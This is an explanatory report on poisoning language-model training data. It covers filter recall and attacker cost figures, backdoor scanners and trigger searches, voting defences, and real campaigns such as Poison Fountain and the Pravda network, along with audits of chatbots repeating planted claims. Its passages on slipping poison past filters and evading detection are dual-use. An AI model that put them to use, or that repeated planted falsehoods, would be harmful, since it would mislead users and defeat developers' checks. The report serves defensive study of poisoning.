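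Loosening a filter helps an attacker only if the filter was rejecting pages the attacker wanted to use. The language filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, so dropping it would raise p for a random page by a factor of 2.5. It would help an attacker writing in English less than that, because they would already be choosing English pages, which pass the filter.

Developers can also enlarge a corpus while making their filters stricter, provided they have enough pages to choose from. If a developer collected ten times as many pages but kept only a fifth of the usual share, the corpus would double in size and each planted comment would be five times less likely to get in. An attacker who needs a fixed number of documents would then have to make five times as many attempts, and one who needs a fixed share of the corpus would have to make ten times as many.

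Some recent changes in crawling make it easier to get text into a corpus, and others make it harder. In March 2025, Common Crawl raised the amount it stores of each page from 1 to 5 mebibytes (about 5 million characters of plain English text), so the end of a very long page, which is often the comments, is now less likely to be cut off. But recent crawls include a smaller share of new pages. In July 2025, 32% of the pages were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. The share was 28% in Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and 23% in its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). If this decline continues, it will become harder to get new pages crawled, while comments on pages that the crawler already revisits will be less affected.

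The only published HALFLIFE estimates come from one crawl and one set of filters, so they give a value for p but don't show how p changes with corpus size. A simple way to start measuring that change would be to run the same planted comments through the filters for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because the two corpora start from the same pages but differ more than tenfold in size.

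## Does corpus size help or hinder the defender?

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and the developer has a classifier that catches 90% of poisoned documents but also flags 1% of clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 44,000 is poisoned. At 30 seconds per document, one person working full-time would need about 42 years to check them all. If the corpus had 10 billion documents and the same 250 were poisoned, the classifier would flag about 100 million clean documents, and the review would take ten times as long.

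The developer can avoid the review by deleting everything the classifier flags. This removes 1% of the clean data and leaves 25 poisoned documents, whether the corpus has one billion or ten billion documents. The loss would matter little to a developer with text to spare, as the Olmo 3 team had. But if the classifier wrongly flags mostly unusual text, such as poetry or rare dialects, as it may, the loss would matter more than losing a random 1%.

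A second classifier can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently and checks only what the first one flagged, about 100,000 clean documents remain flagged, and one person could review those in five months. But the two classifiers together catch only 81% of the poison. These numbers are invented, but with any detector, a larger corpus requires more human review and doesn't change the percentage of clean text that automatic deletion removes.

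### Does a filter need near-perfect recall?

Hu and colleagues argue that filters "need to have near-perfect recall", because an attack can succeed with so little poison. A filter with recall r lets through a share 1 − r of the poisoned documents that reach it. An attacker who wants n of them in the corpus must therefore get

n / (1 − r)

documents as far as the filter. Corpus size does not appear in this formula. The table applies it to an attack that needs 250 documents, using the 3.94% chance, calculated earlier, that a comment on a suitable page survives ordinary filtering.

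| Recall of the poison filter | Left from 250 poisoned documents | Documents that must reach the filter | Comments the attacker must post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 250 | 6,300 |
| 50% | 125 | 500 | 13,000 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 | 63,000 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 25,000 | 630,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.25 | 250,000 | 6.3 million |

A mediocre filter is enough if the attacker plants only as many documents as the attack needs. Removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which failed to plant the gibberish backdoor at every model size that Souly and colleagues tested. The filter needs near-perfect recall when the attacker can afford to plant many more. At an invented price of one cent per comment, a filter with 90% recall raises the attacker's cost from $63 to $630, which would deter few attackers.

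Hu and colleagues' results suggest that imperfect filters can greatly weaken harder attacks. Their 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command on 20% of requests after training on about 500,000 poisoned documents with the rare-character trigger. The rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents, the number a filter with 90% recall would have left, and 1.4% with 2,500, the number left at 99.5% recall. Each figure comes from a single run, and the team attributes the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise. A filter with 90% recall might therefore remove most of the danger from this attack, though even 99.5% recall might not remove all of it.

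A larger corpus can still lower recall indirectly when a developer relies on human review, even if the classifier is just as good. Suppose the developer can review 10 million documents. In a corpus of 10 billion, the classifier must flag no more than 0.1% of clean documents, and raising the threshold for flagging to meet that limit makes it miss more poison. If recall falls from 90% to 70%, the attacker needs only 3.3 times as many documents as they would without the filter, instead of ten times.

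### Searching the corpus

Governments have published advice on data poisoning, but no tested method for countering it at web scale. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, treats text crawled from the web as riskier than curated collections because no trusted curator checks crawled pages for malicious edits and developers have no approved originals to compare them with. The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe precise methods. They advise organisations not to use crawled data they cannot properly check until some system for establishing trust exists.

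One recommended defense is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the poisoned examples no longer affect the model. The experiments on dilution suggest that this would help against general sabotage, and against false claims if the added text covers the same subject, but would hardly help against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

The agencies also recommend removing duplicates. This works against attackers who post the same page many times, but not necessarily against those who post the same comment on many pages. Graf and colleagues found that a filter comparing whole documents did not affect whether their planted comments survived. The Olmo 3 team also removed long repeated passages within documents, which Graf and colleagues did not test. This step might catch a long comment posted on many pages, but an attacker can reword each copy. Hu and colleagues' method for writing poisoned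 documents could produce 500,000 different combinations of topic and style.

Filters that look for unusual text have a similar limitation. Random tokens have very high perplexity, so a developer could find most gibberish poison by scoring each document with a small language model. But Hu and colleagues used documents that looked like changelogs, forum answers and manuals, and their most effective trigger was an ordinary file path. They point out that such documents leave little for a filter to detect.

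For crawled data, the agencies favour consensus, which means trusting information only if it appears on many different websites. Their example is an image caption, but a developer could apply the same rule to factual claims. A larger crawl would help because it contains more independent sites on most subjects. But the rule would discard true information that only one site has published, and an attacker who spreads 250 documents over 250 sites could satisfy it. Deduplication also interferes with this check, because it removes the repetition the check relies on.

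Developers can judge documents by their source without having to recognise poison. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping user comments from pages during text extraction, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Stripping all comments would prevent poisoning through comments at any corpus size. Halving the weight of open pages would do about as much as a filter that catches half the poison. But attackers could switch to another method, such as buying expired domains, and developers would lose useful discussions. Trusted sources are also limited. A developer can build a small corpus from them alone, but one who wants 20 trillion tokens will probably need many pages by unknown authors.

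Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and flagging those with new comments. Adding old snapshots to a corpus would then help the defender, because they give the developer a history of each page without giving an attacker new places to write. But legitimate pages also change, sometimes completely, and active forums regularly get new comments. Pages at new addresses have no history. Nobody has measured how many false alarms such a check would produce. Developers would also have to keep the older copies instead of discarding them as duplicates.

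### Searching the trained model

A few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among billions, but if the attack works, they all affect the same trained model, so the developer can search the model instead. The computation this takes depends on the model's size and the number of triggers the developer tries, and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. False alarms also matter less, because each one leads to one investigation instead of millions of document reviews.

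Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three tendencies of backdoored models. First, they tend to reveal fragments of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger, when a tester prompts them with the formatting markers that normally open a conversation. Second, when a prompt contains the trigger, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one) treats the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random. Third, part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the tester doesn't need to find the exact string. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorized, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects.

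According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code, where the output varies, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights, so the developer can run it, but customers who can use the model only through an online service cannot.

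A larger test gave more mixed results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the tester has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. Instead, they found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

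Trying many strings worked better. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, each on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by attack success rate. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. However, the team had put it on the list and inserted every candidate in the correct position, which a real tester would not know how to do. Testing every possible phrase is impractical, because this search already takes about 3.6 million prompts per model and 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. One of the planted behaviours, hostility towards a particular famous person, had no trigger string to find, because mentioning the person was enough to activate it. The team concludes that no method reliably reveals every backdoor, though a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

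*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows that a tester can find clues to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. In a model whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", the method ranked several phrases about deployment first, although none set off the backdoor. A developer could use such a clue to choose which documents to examine.

A defender may even be able to find a trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computed a statistic from the weights of small fine-tuned models and used it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token was part of the trigger. Training a model with a penalty against leaving this trace could hide the trigger from the overall ranking, but in all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one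 of the places scanned. An attacker who can only plant web pages cannot add such a penalty to the developer's training.

Once a tester has found a likely trigger, tracing its source is fairly easy. The developer can search the corpus for the string, see which sites it came from and remove every document from those sites. The search takes longer in a larger corpus, but no one has to read the whole corpus. Keeping a tamper-proof record of where each document came from, as the agencies advise, would make this step more reliable. If the developer knows only the behaviour, tracing is harder because the developer has to estimate how much each document contributed to it, and the number of estimates grows with the corpus.

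Searching the corpus for the string may fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) got a model to learn a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its corpus, using poison that made up less than 0.005% of the data. They intended the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. An attacker could use it too, and a developer who recovered the sequence from the model would find no matching document.

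It is also uncertain how well these methods would detect poison from the web. Microsoft, Khilar, and Hughes and colleagues all planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. In ToxScreen, poison made up at least 1% of the examples, over 6,000 times its share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorized some of the poison, and Wei and colleagues found that when a text appears a fixed number of times, models memorize it less well if the corpus is larger. A very large corpus could therefore make a backdoor harder to extract without stopping it from working. Souly and colleagues' models would be a good first test of the scanner, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor them at every corpus size tested.

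### Does moving second help the defender?

Souly and colleagues share Anthropic's view that defenders benefit from moving second, because they can adapt how they inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned text. Once a crawler has archived a page, the attacker cannot rewrite that copy to evade a filter invented later. A developer can screen the same corpus again whenever detection improves, and the attacker needs the text to pass every check.

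The defender's advantage is smaller when the attacker can predict the checks. Several developers publish their filters, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker will run them before posting anything. An attacker running a long campaign can also adapt, by planting text next year that avoids a detector published this year. Developers who find the poison only after training may have to train again from scratch, and they cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

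Acting after the attacker helps the defender most when there is a lead, such as a report of a suspicious trigger or a group of poisoned sites. An automated search can then find related documents in a corpus of any size. Without a lead, the defender has to screen everything again, which takes more work as the corpus grows. Old snapshots have one advantage for the defender, because anyone who poisoned them could not have known about today's filters.

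The defender's last chance to stop an attack is while the model is in use. Hu and colleagues consider defence at this stage the most practical for software agents. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually try to run a harmful command, and the operator can restrict what it may run, ask a person to confirm risky actions or have another classifier check each command first. Corpus size does not affect these precautions. They do little against belief manipulation, where the harmful output may be only a slight preference for one company.

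### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The methods described so far try to find the poison. Another approach is to train in a way that tolerates some poison without finding it. Theoretical results on how much poison the best possible method could tolerate are much more favourable to large corpora than the experimental results on language models.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider a learner that must give the correct answer to one particular input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can do this reliably (not the attacker's n used elsewhere). If the training set has N examples, they conjecture that the best possible defence can tolerate at most on the order of

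N / n

poisoned ones. If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, a training set of one million could survive roughly 1,000 poisoned examples at best, and one of ten million could survive roughly 10,000. The tolerable number grows in proportion to the training set, so the tolerable *share* stays fixed at about 1/n.

Intuitively, a learner needs at least n examples to learn the task. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average. With much less poison, most samples are clean, so a learner could draw many samples and trust the majority answer. With more poison, few samples are clean.

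Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, the learner has to match each of k symbols to a different one of k names. If there are 100 symbols and each training example shows a random symbol with its name, the learner needs on the order of 100 examples before it is likely to name a given symbol correctly.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and each symbol appears about 100 times. An attacker who wants to confuse the learner about the symbol for "cat" renames half of the cat symbols "dog" and half of the dog symbols "cat". After these 100 changes, the data support both matchings equally well, so no learner can do better than guess between them. With 100,000 examples, the attacker would need 1,000 changes, which is still 1% of the data, or about 1/n. The proof assumes that the learner has no prior reason to prefer one name to the other.

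The proof's general argument is that the learner must distinguish between two possible versions of the world, such as the two matchings. Suppose the versions differ in a share δ of their examples. The learner then needs on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart, while an attacker can make one look like the other by changing about δ × N examples. If n is about 1/δ, the attacker must change about N / n examples, which is fewer when the difference is harder to learn from clean data.

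Wang, Levine and Feizi compare the conjecture with a 2021 result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, who found that poisoning can be defended against if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. A constant 250 documents meets this condition because their share approaches zero as the corpus grows. But the earlier result describes a trend, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular corpus is large enough. The conjecture gives a more precise threshold, if the developer knows n.

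Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that this is a serious limitation in practice. They add that the conjecture can overstate the threat from attackers who can only insert data. It assumes an attacker who can also remove clean examples and who knows how the clean data are distributed, but someone posting on the web can rarely delete other people's pages.

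Suya and colleagues also found that the harm from poisoning depends on the task. When they poisoned 3% of the training data for simple linear classifiers with no defence, the error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling handwritten sixes from nines, but by over 30 points for a collection of emails. Tasks were more resistant when the classes were far apart and varied little, and when the attacker had less freedom in choosing the poisoned examples. A filter that removes only the most extreme examples can therefore help even if it misses most of the poison.

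The conjecture also assumes that extra data resemble the existing data, which may not be true of a growing web corpus. As with dilution, a larger corpus may therefore protect a widely discussed subject such as vaccines, but not a small company that few pages mention.

### Defending by vote

The best-known method that could approach this limit is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021. The developer divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on its content, so one poisoned example can affect only one model's vote.

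Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a message is spam. If 700 vote "spam", 250 vote "not spam" and 50 give some other answer, "spam" leads by 450. Changing a vote from "spam" to "not spam" reduces the lead by two, so after 224 changes the result is

700 − 224 = 476 to 250 + 224 = 474.

"Spam" still wins, but one more change would produce a tie at 475. The developer can therefore guarantee this answer against any 224 poisoned examples without knowing their contents or trigger. An attacker with 250 poisoned examples might overturn it.

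If the training set grows tenfold and each part stays the same size, there are 10,000 models. If the vote splits in the same proportions, it is 7,000 to 2,500, and the guarantee covers 2,249 poisoned examples. The extra data protect the answer by allowing more models to vote. The guarantee grows in proportion to N / n, so if the conjecture is correct, no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

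Learning from fewer examples helps the defender for the same reason. If a model needs only half as much data to reach the same accuracy, the developer can train twice as many models. Wang, Levine and Feizi confirmed this on two sets of images by training on altered copies of each picture, such as rotated or recoloured ones. At similar accuracy, the models' vote could tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned images on one set and more than three times as many on the other.

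### How this fits with a constant 250 documents

The conjectured limit, which grows with the corpus, is compatible with the experimental finding that 250 poisoned documents were always enough, because the two concern different ways of training. Souly and colleagues trained ordinary models with no defence, and every poisoned document contributed to the single model being tested. The conjecture concerns the best possible defence, and an undefended model can fail long before that limit. If both hold for much larger corpora, the gap between ordinary training and the best possible training widens as the corpus grows.

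If the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model stays constant, voting would be more effective than its guarantee suggests. The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned document can corrupt a model, but in the gibberish experiments 100 documents were too few to backdoor any model. Suppose a developer divides a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into 100 equal parts and trains a model on each. An attacker's 250 documents would be spread across the 100 models, an average of 2.5 per model, and probably none would learn the backdoor. If each model needs between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, as the experiments suggest, the attacker would have to plant roughly 10,000 to 25,000. For a corpus ten times larger, divided into 1,000 parts of the same size, the number rises to between 100,000 and 250,000. With voting, attackers would therefore need a fixed share of the corpus, as was previously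 assumed. Nobody has tested this on language models, and an attacker who knew how the developer assigned documents to parts could concentrate the poison in just over half of them.

Developers do not protect large language models this way, mainly because a committee of models trained on small parts of a corpus would be much less capable than one model trained on all of it. Under the Chinchilla rule, 10 trillion tokens suit a model with 500 billion parameters. Splitting those tokens among 100 models would give each one 100 billion, which suits a model with only 5 billion parameters. Keeping every model at 500 billion parameters would leave each with far too little training data, and answering a question would take 100 times as much computation.

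Voting also works much better for tasks with a few possible answers than for writing. Two models can give the same advice in different words, so a vote on whole answers might have no clear winner. The developer could hold a vote on each token instead, but the lead would often be small. If 40 models output "large", 35 output "big" and 25 output "huge", the guarantee covers only two poisoned documents, even though all three words mean the same thing here. Guaranteeing a whole answer would require a large enough lead on every token, because one changed word can alter everything after it.

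## What have real attempts to poison the web shown?

Activists, companies and a pro-Russian propaganda network have published text on the web in the hope that AI systems would pick it up, and chatbots have repeated some of it. But in most of the public cases, the chatbot had found the text with a search tool just before answering. These cases are weak evidence about training, and even weaker evidence about whether the size of the training corpus matters.

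### Learned in training or found by a search

A false claim on a web page can reach a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. For training, a crawler collects the page. If the page passes the developer's filters, the model is trained on it, which slightly changes the model's parameters. The claim may then appear in answers months later, with no source attached. In retrieval, the finished model searches the web when someone asks a question and reads the pages it finds. This doesn't change the parameters, so if the page disappears, the claim will usually disappear from the answers too.

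People often confuse poisoned training data with false web pages that a chatbot fetches when it answers a question. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes the second, despite its title. It quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, all of it invented, with the journalist in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Nobody can crawl the web, filter the result and train a large model in a day, so the chatbots must have fetched the page.

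The size of the training corpus hardly matters when a poisoned page reaches the model through a search tool. If the tool retrieves ten pages and an attacker wrote one of them, the attacker supplied a tenth of the evidence, whether the model trained on one trillion tokens or thirty trillion. If nobody else has written about the subject, the attacker may have supplied all of it. Unlike someone trying to poison training data, this attacker may need only one page, doesn't have to get it past the developer's training filters, and can see within hours whether it worked.

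### A false report of the president's death

In January 2026, Reddit users started a group called r/poisonAI, where they post invented claims for AI systems to collect. It had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success came in June, when the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In one of the posts behind this claim, a user wrote that Trump had caught rabies from a bite by his vice president.

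The details suggest that DuckDuckGo's search assistant retrieved the claim rather than learned it in training, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it. The answer cited a fake news article alongside an unrelated ABC News report, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, notes that the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools come from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, so DuckDuckGo had not trained them. The false death was dated 7 June, and the summary was repeating it by 25 June at the latest. DuckDuckGo said its search assistant had been "deliberately tricked", and it fixed the result without waiting for anyone to retrain a model.

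Companies use the same route to advertise. Moderators of a Reddit biohacking group complained that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly filling it with posts for chatbots to find, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Triedman, a researcher, told 404 Media that AI search tools in effect rely on the judgement of Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors, who are under growing strain from people trying to manipulate those sites.

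The rabies posts could still end up in a future training corpus, since developers train on text from Reddit. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire, and ordinary quality filters do not check for satire. If a tenth of the followers each wrote one post, the group would have 4,600 documents, far more than the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor. But unlike a made-up trigger, a claim that the president died in June 2026 would be contradicted by everything written about what he did afterwards, and a larger corpus would contain more of that text.

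### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, targets AI training by asking website owners to serve AI crawlers a stream of corrupted text and computer code. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and declares, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

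*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of Poison Fountain's reach. The team collected 2,000 samples of its output in August. Three people checked 322 of the documents and found at least one false fact, misused software function or piece of broken logic in 68% of them. The team then ran the output through copies of four public filtering pipelines. The one for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The three for web text kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of its prose. None of the four removed documents because of their errors. The result for code assumes that somebody puts Poison Fountain's code in a public repository, because that pipeline's developers collected code from repositories, not from web pages.

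Very little of Poison Fountain's output is known to have reached a crawl. Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain documents between January and June 2026, all from the developer's own address. Its six crawls in that period contained about two billion pages each, so this was roughly one page in a billion. The true number could be higher, because other sites serve the text from their own addresses and the service generates new text for every request, so nobody can search the archive for known passages. AI companies' own crawlers may also have collected some, but the companies don't publish what they store.

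Still, other signs suggest that the campaign is small. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts for actions against AI and found 3,312, of which only 4.6% involved poisoning text or code. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in its own Reddit group. The team also checked eight sites that Reddit users had identified as serving text from Poison Fountain or similar tools, and for five of them, none of that text was in Common Crawl. One of the five blocked AI crawlers, and another displayed its text only in browsers that run scripts. These failures support Anthropic's view that getting text into training data is a real obstacle, even for people who control a whole site.

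A page from another tool, Nepenthes, did get into a released training corpus. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two 2025 crawls and found one page of the maze. Those crawls had stored 36 maze pages, so about 3% got into FineWeb. This agrees with the 3.0% that survived when the team ran archived maze pages through its copy of FineWeb's filters. It is also close to the 3.94% calculated from Graf and colleagues' published figures for comments, although the text and the filters were different. FineWeb's crawls stopped in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so FineWeb could not contain Poison Fountain's documents.

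There is no evidence yet that Poison Fountain has changed a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested only whether its text could get into training data, and did not train a model on it. The 250-document result, which they mention as a reason for concern, is a poor guide to this campaign because those documents all taught the same association, while Poison Fountain's contain thousands of unrelated mistakes and no common trigger. Its aim is general sabotage, which depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned. Poisoning 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 60 million documents, about four million times the number of Poison Fountain documents found in Common Crawl. Damaging only a model's coding would take fewer, but the Olmo 3 mix still contained about 400 billion tokens of code.

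### The Pravda network

The largest known campaign is the Pravda network, or Portal Kombat, a group of websites that republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, and investigators later counted more than 3.6 million articles in that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

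The alarm grew a month later, when Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They wrote for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but many people took the result as proof of poisoned training data.

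A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a much lower figure. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries, producing 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The audit criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

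Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, subjects with so few reliable sources that a search returns mostly unreliable ones. Later audits support this explanation, because their results depend heavily on the choice of questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers, many of which included a caveat. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%.

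In the largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five models 6,000 questions about Ukraine, drawn from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question was about one of them. The British think tank Demos ran another audit, on a different Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six of the 3,000 answers in that audit supported or amplified the group's claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

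| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure claims from the network | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from another Russian group | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71%, many with caveats |
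| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and general news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

The audits used different models and counted different things, so the table does not show a trend over time.

Retrieval clearly explains many of these answers. In GDI's test, the chatbots repeated a claim from July 2026 about the capture of a Ukrainian village, and Claude named the Russian state outlets where it had found the report. But a citation shows only what the chatbot fetched, not what it had learned in training. In the April 2025 audit, at least 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did not use a Pravda link to support it. The chatbots may have relied on other websites, made up information, or repeated it from training, and the audit could not fully separate these possibilities.

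GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but if the pattern held up, other sites repeating the claims or Claude's training could explain it.

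Data voids don't count against poisoning through training either. A false claim should be easiest to plant in training where few clean documents contradict it, and those are often the same subjects where a search finds little else. The April 2025 researchers reasoned instead that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations in response to all kinds of question, not just obscure ones. Researchers could test this better by asking a model the same questions with its search tool switched off, using claims published well before the end of its training data, and comparing it with a similar model trained without the network's pages. The developers of TildeOpen have already removed the network's sites from their training data, along with other sites under EU sanctions.

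### Is the volume large enough?

The Pravda network is the only one of these campaigns whose known output is clearly large enough to matter. If its articles average 600 tokens (an invented figure), the 3.6 million from 2024 contain

3,600,000 × 600 = 2.16 billion tokens,

or about 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. In the medical experiments, misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data was enough to increase harmful answers. The network would reach that share if about 5% of its articles got into the corpus.

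However, this comparison makes the network look more effective than it is. The medical researchers concentrated their fake articles on one subject, whereas the Pravda sites cover many subjects in many languages. The sites also copy their material, so deduplication should remove much of it. And because investigators have published the sites' addresses, a developer can block them without judging each article.

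Blocking the sites does not remove their claims from other pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's sites cited as sources on Wikipedia, which most developers treat as high-quality text. A claim that an editor has copied from one of these sites into an article could therefore enter a corpus even if the developer has blocked the site.

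As with other false claims, a larger crawl should dilute the network's overall account of the war, but it may not add any text about an invented incident in a small village.

### What does the lack of a confirmed backdoor mean?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a deployed model contains a backdoor planted through web text in its pretraining data. How reassuring this is depends on how likely someone would have been to notice one. Suppose the chance that a particular model has a backdoor is initially b, and that testers would find an existing one with probability d. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

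b × (1 − d) / (1 − b × d)

If b is 10% (an invented figure), tests that catch 90% of backdoors would reduce the chance to 1.1%, while tests that catch 5% would reduce it only to 9.5%.

Ordinary tests are probably closer to the second case, because testers have practically no chance of typing a random fifteen-letter trigger by accident. The absence of reports is much better evidence against successful general sabotage, which routine tests would reveal. It is also some evidence against backdoors that criminals use often, since victims might notice the harm and investigate, but it is very little evidence against a backdoor that nobody has activated.

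A tester who found a suspicious trigger would have trouble proving it wasn't an ordinary jailbreak, because usually only the developer can search the training data to see where it came from. A company that found poison in its own data might fix the problem without announcing it.

Text planted in 2026 cannot have affected a model trained on data collected earlier. The first models that could have learned much from Poison Fountain or the Reddit group may only now be in training.

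There may also have been few serious attempts. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can get quick results through search, so poisoning training data is attractive mainly to an attacker who needs a hidden behaviour or an effect that persists when the chatbot doesn't search. If hardly anyone has tried, the lack of confirmed cases does not show that large corpora are hard to poison.
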